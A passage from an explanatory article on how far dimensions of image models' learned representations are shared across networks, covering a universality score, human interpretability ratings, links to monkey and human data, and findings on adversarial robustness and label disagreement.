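universality of a dimension = average over the other models of cos²(the dimension, its match)

with a correction for chance. Scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at only about 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64% of the highest score that could be expected. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored close to the minimum. The agreement must therefore come mainly from training, rather than from the photographs or the architecture alone.

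Human raters could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones, which usually grouped objects by kind. However, the less universal dimensions contributed just as much to a model's pattern of similarities, so a researcher who studied only the universal, interpretable dimensions would miss a large part of what each model represents.

Mahner and colleagues found no single design choice that explains universality. Universality was related to neither the number of parameters nor accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Some of their other comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. For instance, among ten networks trained without labels, those trained with one family of methods scored much higher than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. Models with more universal dimensions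 better predicted both the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of similarity (0.76).

Two models can group animals by computing quite different things, and this study did not compare their weights. Two models can also use similar features differently. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that image models converge on the same representations if trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich confirmed this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) for models trained on the full ImageNet dataset, using four measures of similarity. The trend was not consistent for two smaller datasets.

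The more resistant models gave ordinary photographs the same label less often, even when their representations had become more alike. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the representation into a label. Retraining only that layer made the models' labels more similar.
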